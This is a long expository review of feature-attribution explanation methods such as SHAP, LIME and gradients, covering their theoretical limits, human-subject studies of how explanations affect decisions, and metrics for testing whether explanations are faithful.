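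They also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input only 7.0%. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory or publication date. In 32% they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

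Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or had no answer, which is 12 of these 14 people.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to change how the model is trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between the methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This makes the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a reviewer still has to test each explanation against the model.

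Even a single method can produce conflicting attributions when a developer retrains the model. *Signal or noise?* compared attributions across neural networks that classify electrocardiograms and differed only in their random starting point. All the networks performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one can stand in for another. Suppose job and postcode correspond exactly in a bank's loan records, and one training run produces a model that uses job while another produces one that uses postcode. The ranking must either change between the models or be unfaithful to at least one of them. The bank can avoid both faults by reporting the two features as tied, but then the ranking is incomplete.

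### Inputs that never occur

LIME, marginal SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence all run the model on some off-distribution inputs. The model's scores on those inputs can change the explanation of an ordinary applicant's score.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which two features are equal in every record. Suppose, for example, that a model uses only job and postcode, half of all applicants have both and half have neither, and the model scores these groups 0.75 and 0.25. The average score is 0.5, so for an applicant who has both, SHAP has to divide the 0.25 difference between the two features. To do this with marginal averages, it also needs scores for people who have only one of the two, and the records contain no such people.

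| Score with job only | Score with postcode only | SHAP for job | SHAP for postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |

The four models give every real applicant the same score, but the attribution for having a job ranges from −0.125 to 0.375. In the last row, having a job appears to count against the applicant.

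Conditional averages give each feature 0.125 in all four models, so only marginal averages can distinguish the models, as with the second bank's postcode model. This advantage is weaker for a trained model than for a formula someone chose deliberately, because the trained model's scores for inputs absent from its training data may be accidental.

The gap also makes deception possible. Slack and colleagues (2020), whom Krishna and colleagues cite, showed that developers can build models that hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP.

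### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular attribution methods do not support the conclusion that a feature with a high attribution is related to the outcome. People often read attributions this way. A doctor might distrust a diagnosis if the attribution highlights something unconnected with the disease, and a scientist might take a highlighted gene as a lead.

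The simplest counterexample has two features and appears in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The outcome z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

x1 = z + η, x2 = η

The noise η is independent of z, so anyone who guesses z from x2 alone does no better than chance. But a model that has both features can subtract the noise:

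x1 − x2 = z + η − η = z

This model is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x2 is as important as x1 if importance is measured by the size of the weight, even though x2 contains no information about the outcome. Features like x2 are called suppressors because a model can use them to suppress noise in another feature.

Suppose the noise is also either 1 or −1, with equal probability. SHAP then gives the following attributions when z is 1, and the same values with opposite signs when z is −1.

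| η | x1 | x2 | Output | Marginal SHAP (x1, x2) | Conditional SHAP (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the second row, marginal SHAP gives x2 all the credit, while conditional SHAP gives it half. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces suppression to collider bias, a link that appears between two independent causes once their common effect is known. Here z and the noise jointly produce x1. If x1 is known to be 0, the two must cancel out, so z can be worked out from the noise.

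The problem affects most of the methods described so far. Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that assign importance to suppressors includes gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. In the example, permutation importance assigns importance to x2 because shuffling it raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 4. The problem also affects inherently interpretable models, such as the example's x1 − x2.

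Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. An attribution for age could then lead a doctor to think age affects the risk of the disease.

The best reply is that the attribution is faithful, because the model does use x2. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the outcome, and most attribution methods are designed to measure the first. On this view, the mistake is to read the first as the second. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want to know which features a model uses, for instance to remove unused ones. But they object that the usual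 purposes of an explanation, such as judging whether a model is sound or finding something to change in the world, also require knowing how the data arose.

Feature attributions can mislead a reviewer who is checking for discrimination. Suppose that x2 is a protected attribute, such as sex, and x1 is a test score partly affected by it. A model that computes x1 − x2 gives the attribute a large weight, but its output is statistically independent of the attribute. If the reviewer has x2 removed, its attribution falls to zero, but the decisions become more closely related to the protected attribute because the model can now use only x1. The original model breaks a rule against any use of the attribute but satisfies a rule against unequal outcomes, and the attribution cannot show which rule should apply.

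One remedy is the Pattern method, which replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example, this gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Later versions cover non-linear models. However, *cc-Shapley* argues that looking at features one at a time is not enough. If the outcome is "yes" exactly when two coin tosses differ, neither toss alone is related to the outcome, so both get a covariance of zero even though together they determine the outcome.

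### The impossibility theorem

Readers of an attribution often want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the model's output. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an engineer may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions for complex models.

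The theorem covers every method that is linear and complete in the sense used for Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, the baseline income is 0, and an applicant earns 50,000. By completeness, income's attribution must equal the score at 50,000 minus the score at 0.

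| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 50,000 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Raises the score |
| Peaks at 40,000, then falls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Lowers the score |
| Falls at first, then rises | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Raises the score |

The first two models give the same attribution but call for opposite advice. The third gives income an attribution of zero although the score responds to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, there is a model that combines any given attribution with any given local behaviour. The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously within a range around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces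 elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

The phrase "random guessing" has an exact meaning in the theorem. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true. Both take the worst case over all models with that behaviour. The theorem states that

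specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The theorem therefore means that a user who relies on the attribution alone is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. It does not mean that users will be wrong half the time on real models.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random, they prove that the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain baselines. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether a feature's attribution could be used to predict which direction of change in that feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's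 range in either direction.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This version of LIME sampled close to the input, so its result may not apply to LIME's default settings, which sample from a much wider area. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but these tests treated each pixel as a feature, and people who look at a heatmap usually care about regions.

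These results undermine a common use of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' estimated survival. The third model in the table shows why this does not follow. The theorem does not invalidate Shapley values as a way to divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline among the features, so a bank that only wants to report that division can still use them.

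The theorem also leaves several ways to answer the original question. If the model is linear, complete and linear methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and has

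sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 queries to exceed 90% sensitivity.

### When a local explanation is informative

The impossibility theorem concerns specific questions about one feature, whereas Günther and colleagues ask whether a local explanation reveals anything substantial about the model at all. They represent what the reader already knows as a class of possible models. Learning the prediction for one input rules out every model that would have predicted something else, and learning the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models form a less complex class than before.

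To measure complexity, they use Rademacher complexity, which is a class's ability to fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σ_i · f(x_i) ]

Here x_1 to x_n are random inputs, each σ_i is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over both. A class of models that can match any random labels has a high value. If the explanation leaves this value unchanged, the models consistent with it can still give almost any output on other inputs.

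Under this definition, an explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The score is 0.8 because the score is 0.8" is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. A gradient for a decision tree rules out very little. The tree's output is constant except at its splits, so the gradient is almost always zero, and the reader learns only that no split passes exactly through this input. For a linear model, however, one prediction and one gradient determine the whole model.

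| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is not certain to be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

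The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's outputs across much of the input space. But the attributions for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with that applicant. When features are continuous, a deep tree can behave in almost any way on other inputs without changing the attributions. SHAP can be uninformative even for models that add up a separate function of each feature. It recovers each function's contribution exactly, but if those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, the contribution of an income of 50,000 gives no information about the contribution of 51,000.

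Some explanations remain informative for complex models because they cover a region rather than a single point. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 guarantees the same decision for practically everyone who satisfies its rule. A counterfactual known to be the closest guarantees that no smaller change would reverse the decision. Günther and colleagues point out that counterfactual software only searches for a nearby input with a different result, so it cannot give this guarantee.

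A developer can also certify a gradient explanation by stating a radius r and a number δ such that, for any two inputs within r of the applicant, the gradients differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee makes the gradient informative for any differentiable model with limited slopes. For example, if the slope for low debt is 0.3 and δ is small, an auditor knows that the slope is also close to 0.3 for similar applicants. But someone has to verify the certificate, and the gradient provides no evidence for it.

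One objection is that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods probe the model on other inputs, so their results should rule out some model behavior on those inputs. They also doubt that anyone could formally evaluate a method if each explanation had no bearing on other cases. This reply is persuasive for an auditor, who needs to draw conclusions about other cases, but less so for an applicant who wants one counterfactual. The applicant can check it with a single run of the model and may not care about anyone else's score.

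How far the result applies in practice depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If a bank tells its auditor that the model is a tree with at most three levels, SHAP is informative by Günther and colleagues' definition. But that definition does not measure how much the auditor learns, and Günther and colleagues leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

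## What explanations do for the people who use them

Even when an explanation is faithful to the model, a loan officer may misread it or find it so convincing that they approve an application they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers study such effects by giving people a model's advice with and without explanations and comparing what they do.

| Outcome | Usual measurement |
|---|---|
| Understanding | How well people can guess the model's output for a new case |
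| Trust | How people rate their confidence in the system |
| Reliance | How often or how closely people follow the advice |
| Noticing errors | How far people depart from advice that is wrong |
| Decision accuracy | How often the final decision is right |

An explanation that improves one outcome may not improve another. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it, and people can have either without the other. Research covers these outcomes unevenly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 23 studies under task performance and only two under reliance.

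Reliance needs its own measurement because overall accuracy can hide a change in it. Suppose the bank's model gives an officer the right advice for 80% of applicants, and the officer can only approve or decline. Then

accuracy = 0.8 · (share of right advice accepted) + 0.2 · (share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose a model's advice is right 80% of the time. An officer who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 50% of the wrong advice will be right 82% of the time. If explanations make the officer more willing to agree, the officer might accept 95% of the right advice but reject only 30% of the wrong advice. Accuracy is still 82%, but the officer catches fewer of the model's mistakes. Accepting wrong advice in this way is called over-reliance.

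### Small gains over advice alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. On average, people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added little compared with advice alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar examples) made no significant difference.

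Another approach is to keep the person's judgment separate from the AI's and combine the two afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with giving people AI advice and explanations, in 16 experimental conditions involving 1,423 people. Combining separate judgments was more accurate in 11 of them. It was less accurate only in detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than chance and so had little to contribute.

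### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York. One group worked without a model. The others all saw the same predictions from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or a black box.

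People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they didn't follow the predictions any more closely than the black-box group did, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

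To test whether people noticed errors, the first experiment included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the difference was not significant in either experiment.

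Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked unusual apartments. When a later experiment added a note pointing these out, the difference between the formula and the black box essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its errors better when they had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model. A linear formula is inherently interpretable, so replacing a black box with a simpler model does not by itself solve this problem.

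### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of them and found that in every case the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

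Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words LIME ranked highest for the reviews and was a short text written by a person for the logic questions.

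On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not change accuracy significantly (88%). The other two tasks showed the same pattern. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the loan officer's case.

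People were not significantly more accurate when a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand than when LIME chose the words. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, which helps only if they can find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

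Two experiments also found no benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% did better than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones.

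### Trust and other ratings

The 2025 meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* found a positive correlation between explainability and trust, but the results varied greatly from study to study. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to charts from seven explanation methods improved people's reported understanding of all seven and significantly raised their reported trust for six.

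People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors rated how useful they found explanations of an AI's advice on treating sepsis, and their ratings did not correlate with whether they followed the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70% of people rated the AI's help useful when it came with the hand-picked phrases, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The phrases did not make people more accurate.

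Higher trust isn't always an improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found four studies in which explanations raised clinicians' trust, three in which they lowered it and three in which they had no effect. In some of the studies where trust fell, the explanation accompanied wrong advice, so clinicians were right to trust it less.

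### Data scientists who misread the charts

Data scientists use explanations to look for faults in models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with a model that predicted income from US census data. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

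The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One saw the spike on the chart, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". Three participants noticed that two columns held the same information about education, so the explanation could divide education's importance between them. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

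Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. When asked what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6% described it accurately and 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half did not understand it at all, and many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. For charts that summarised the whole model, only 1.9% gave an accurate description.

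About half of the respondents saw false charts, on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations no less reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready for deployment.

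People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. This favours inherently interpretable models, although the two groups had different models as well as different charts. People who had worked with machine learning for longer also read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators have suggested that explanations could help clinicians catch a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

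In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, every clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One of the biased models, described in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, linked pneumonia to being 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heatmaps as well as predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

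| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points, and heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them. That improvement was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help a little, but even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI. A heatmap is also poorly suited to exposing a rule about age, because age has no single location on an X-ray.

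Other experiments with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. *Beyond AI advice* analysed data on expert dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on advice without them, while combining independent judgments raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

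Of the 13 studies of clinicians' performance in the scoping review on medicine, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

### When explanations help

Explanations are most likely to help when they let people check the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises earlier research as showing that the benefit depends largely on whether users can verify the AI's output. If the loan officer reads in an explanation that the model found no payslip in the file, the officer can open the file and check. If the explanation instead gives steady work a contribution of −0.225, the officer has nothing to compare the number with.

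The book-review task in Bansal and colleagues' study fits this account. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so the mistakes took little effort to spot. It was also the only one of the three tasks in which explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, by 5% compared with showing its confidence.

An explanation also has to add something its reader doesn't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, all three types of explanation helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, explanations made little difference to how well people judged the sentiment of a text, because they contained almost no useful information that people had not already used. The deception result is weaker evidence that people could check the AI's answers, because people are so poor at that task that they may have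 improved just by agreeing with the AI more often.

The largest recent positive result also involves readers who had much to learn. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 lay people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. Radiologists, who can already read these reports, would have less to gain.

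People may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 370 experimental conditions from 74 studies, comparing each human-AI team with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone. It identifies outcome feedback combined with explanations as a promising way to improve teams, but calls for experiments to test this directly. Feedback is not always enough, since explanations still added nothing when Bansal and colleagues told people after every answer whether they had been right.

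### From experiments to professional work

Many experiments use a proxy task, such as guessing the model's output, in place of a real decision. Bansal and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can lead to misleading conclusions about how well people and an AI will perform together. In the apartment experiments, for example, the two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model but no better at catching its errors. Ratings have the same weakness. In one experiment from the review of medical imaging, 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings don't show whether a doctor would make a better diagnosis.

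Studies of lay people could understate or overstate how much explanations help professionals. A radiologist may notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung, which a lay person would miss, but may also already know everything a correct heatmap could show.

Working conditions also differ from those in the experiments. Bansal and colleagues used reviews with a clear right answer, and participants learned the result at once. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Jabbour and colleagues recruited practising clinicians but tested them on written cases, where a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody and the clinicians could not re-examine a patient.

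## Testing and proving that an explanation is correct

Engineers can test a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes, but there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. Even for the loan formula, the correct figure for the effect of a steady job depends on the question. It is 0.3 as a coefficient, 0.5 as the drop in score for the 0.8 applicant without the job, 0.4 as a Shapley value with the all-zero baseline, and 0.225 as a Shapley value with average data. For a large network, nobody can work out such figures by reading the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that asking people which explanation looks right measures plausibility rather than correctness.

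Testers therefore check an explanation's consequences. For example, if a feature matters to a prediction, removing it should change the output. Formal verification instead starts from a statement precise enough to be true or false, such as "the bank approves this applicant whatever her debt", and tries to prove it.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces the feature that the explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, such as its average, and runs the model again. It then replaces the second feature, the third and so on. The score summarises how quickly the output moves away from the original prediction. An insertion test starts with every feature at its neutral value and restores the original values in order of rank. If the ranking is correct, the output should quickly return to the original prediction.

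The applicant scores 0.8, and deleting a feature sets it to the neutral value, zero. If an explanation ranks the job first and low debt second, deleting them in that order lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3 and then to 0.2. If it ranks low debt first, the score falls to 0.5 and then to 0.2. The first explanation does better because its first deletion lowers the score more.

A good result is evidence that the method found features whose replacement changes the output, in roughly the right order. It doesn't test the size of the attributions, because halving them all would leave the order unchanged. The choice of neutral value also affects the result, and substituting it for features can create off-distribution inputs. A method that uses the same replacements as the test has an advantage, so marginal SHAP was nearly certain to score best in Chen and colleagues' test on loan defaults.

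Features that can substitute for each other cause a further problem. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a job or lives in a particular postcode, and an applicant meets both conditions. Deleting either feature alone doesn't change the decision, so even a correct explanation appears to fail at the first step of the deletion test. In the insertion test, restoring either feature is enough for approval, so the same explanation appears to succeed at the first step.

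### Retraining without the features

In a retraining test, often called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester removes the highest-ranked features from the training and test records, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on records without those features, its errors are less likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. A large fall in accuracy is evidence that the removed features carried information that the others could not replace.

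However, the test measures a different model from the one the explanation described. Suppose postcode matches job in every record, and the original model uses only job. A correct explanation ranks job first. When the tester removes job and retrains, the new model can use postcode instead and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

Retraining tests can also fail for local explanations, which may select different features for removal from different records. If the job field is removed for approved applicants and the debt field for rejected ones, the new model can learn the decision from which field is empty. Its accuracy then stays high even if both fields were important. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each explanation method needs a new model for every number of removed features.

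### Stability under small changes

Stability tests add slight noise to an input and compare the new explanation with the original. The comparison can use the angle between the two lists of attributions, the similarity of their rankings or the overlap between their top features. Close agreement shows that slight noise changes the explanation little.

An explanation method that gave every applicant the same attributions would get a perfect stability score, whatever the model did. A correct explanation can also score badly where the model's output changes sharply between similar applicants.

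### Data with known answers

Testers can also create a case in which they know the answer. They can write the model themselves, as with the loan formula, and check whether a method gives zero to a feature that the formula ignores. Or they can generate data from a known rule, train a model on it and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. The second test is less reliable because the model may not have learned the rule. If the explanation names the wrong features, the model could be at fault rather than the explanation method.

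Testing on a handwritten model does not always settle whether an explanation is correct, even though the formula is known. Conditional SHAP gives postcode an attribution of 0.108 when postcode matches job, although the formula ignores postcode. A tester who requires an attribution of zero is assuming that explanations should describe the formula rather than the associations in the data. Synthetic models also tend to be simpler than real ones, so a method that passes may still fail on a large network.

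### Toolkits and conflicting metrics

Two open-source toolkits collect such tests. Quantus offers more than 30 metrics in six groups: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, randomisation, localisation (whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object) and axiomatic properties such as completeness. OpenXAI combines datasets and trained models with metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people).

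Shared software makes results easier to reproduce, but each metric still depends on a choice about what counts as a correct explanation. For logistic regression, OpenXAI compares attributions with the model's coefficients, which favours gradients because they are proportional to those coefficients. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so it can get a lower score for correctly giving zero to a feature with a large coefficient when the feature is at its average.

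Which method scores best often depends on the metric. Binder and colleagues' test of influential image regions nearly reversed the ranking from the randomisation tests. In the comparison on white-box models, LIME was the least robust method but the most accurate. Averaging several metrics can hide such differences, so a reviewer who needs faithfulness should look at the faithfulness scores separately and check what the software replaced or compared to obtain them.

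### Robustness and fidelity side by side

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used the same predictions to measure stability and the effect of deleting features. Their data on chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar had 253 records, 83 features and four classes. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost (a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees), then used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for 30 test records.

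For robustness, they added random noise to each record ten times and calculated

R(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ D_JS( E(x), E(x + δ_i) )

Here E(x) is the list of attributions, rescaled to add up to 1, δ_i is the noise in trial i, and N is the number of trials. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two lists of shares P and Q:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ · Σ p_j · log(p_j / m_j) + ½ · Σ q_j · log(q_j / m_j), where m_j = (p_j + q_j) / 2

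The divergence is 0 for identical lists and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for lists with no features in common. Explanations that differ noticeably can still have a divergence close to 0. For example, if one explanation gives the job twice as much weight as low debt and the other weights them equally, the divergence is only 0.02 and the robustness is 0.98.

For fidelity, they replaced the top k features with their averages and calculated

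F_k(x) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

Their own formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. They then averaged F_k over five values of k, from 3 to 82, and defined a Trust Score as the mean of robustness and fidelity.

The paper says a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. Its formula gives the opposite, since F_k is 1 when removing them changes nothing. The paper's results follow the formula, because fidelity mostly falls as more features are removed. The table therefore converts fidelity for the top three features back into the average change in output.

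| Model | Method | Robustness | Change after removing top three | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.902 | 14.2% | 0.850 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.700 | 12.5% | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.978 | 38.0% | 0.799 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.658 | 37.8% | 0.640 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.694 | 16.1% | 0.729 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.738 | 1.6% | 0.812 |

For the neural network, Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that LIME's top three features are important, but removing them barely changed the output. Removing SHAP's top three had ten times the effect. If the Trust Score used 1 − F instead of F, SHAP would score higher than LIME on this model, at about 0.47 to 0.43.

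The highest robustness score also needs careful interpretation. For some records, SHAP gave every feature of the XGBoost model an attribution of zero. To calculate the divergence, the researchers added a tiny number to each attribution, so two all-zero explanations count as identical and perfectly robust. They think the zeros result from the model's extreme confidence. But SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline value, so all-zero attributions can be correct only when the prediction equals the baseline.

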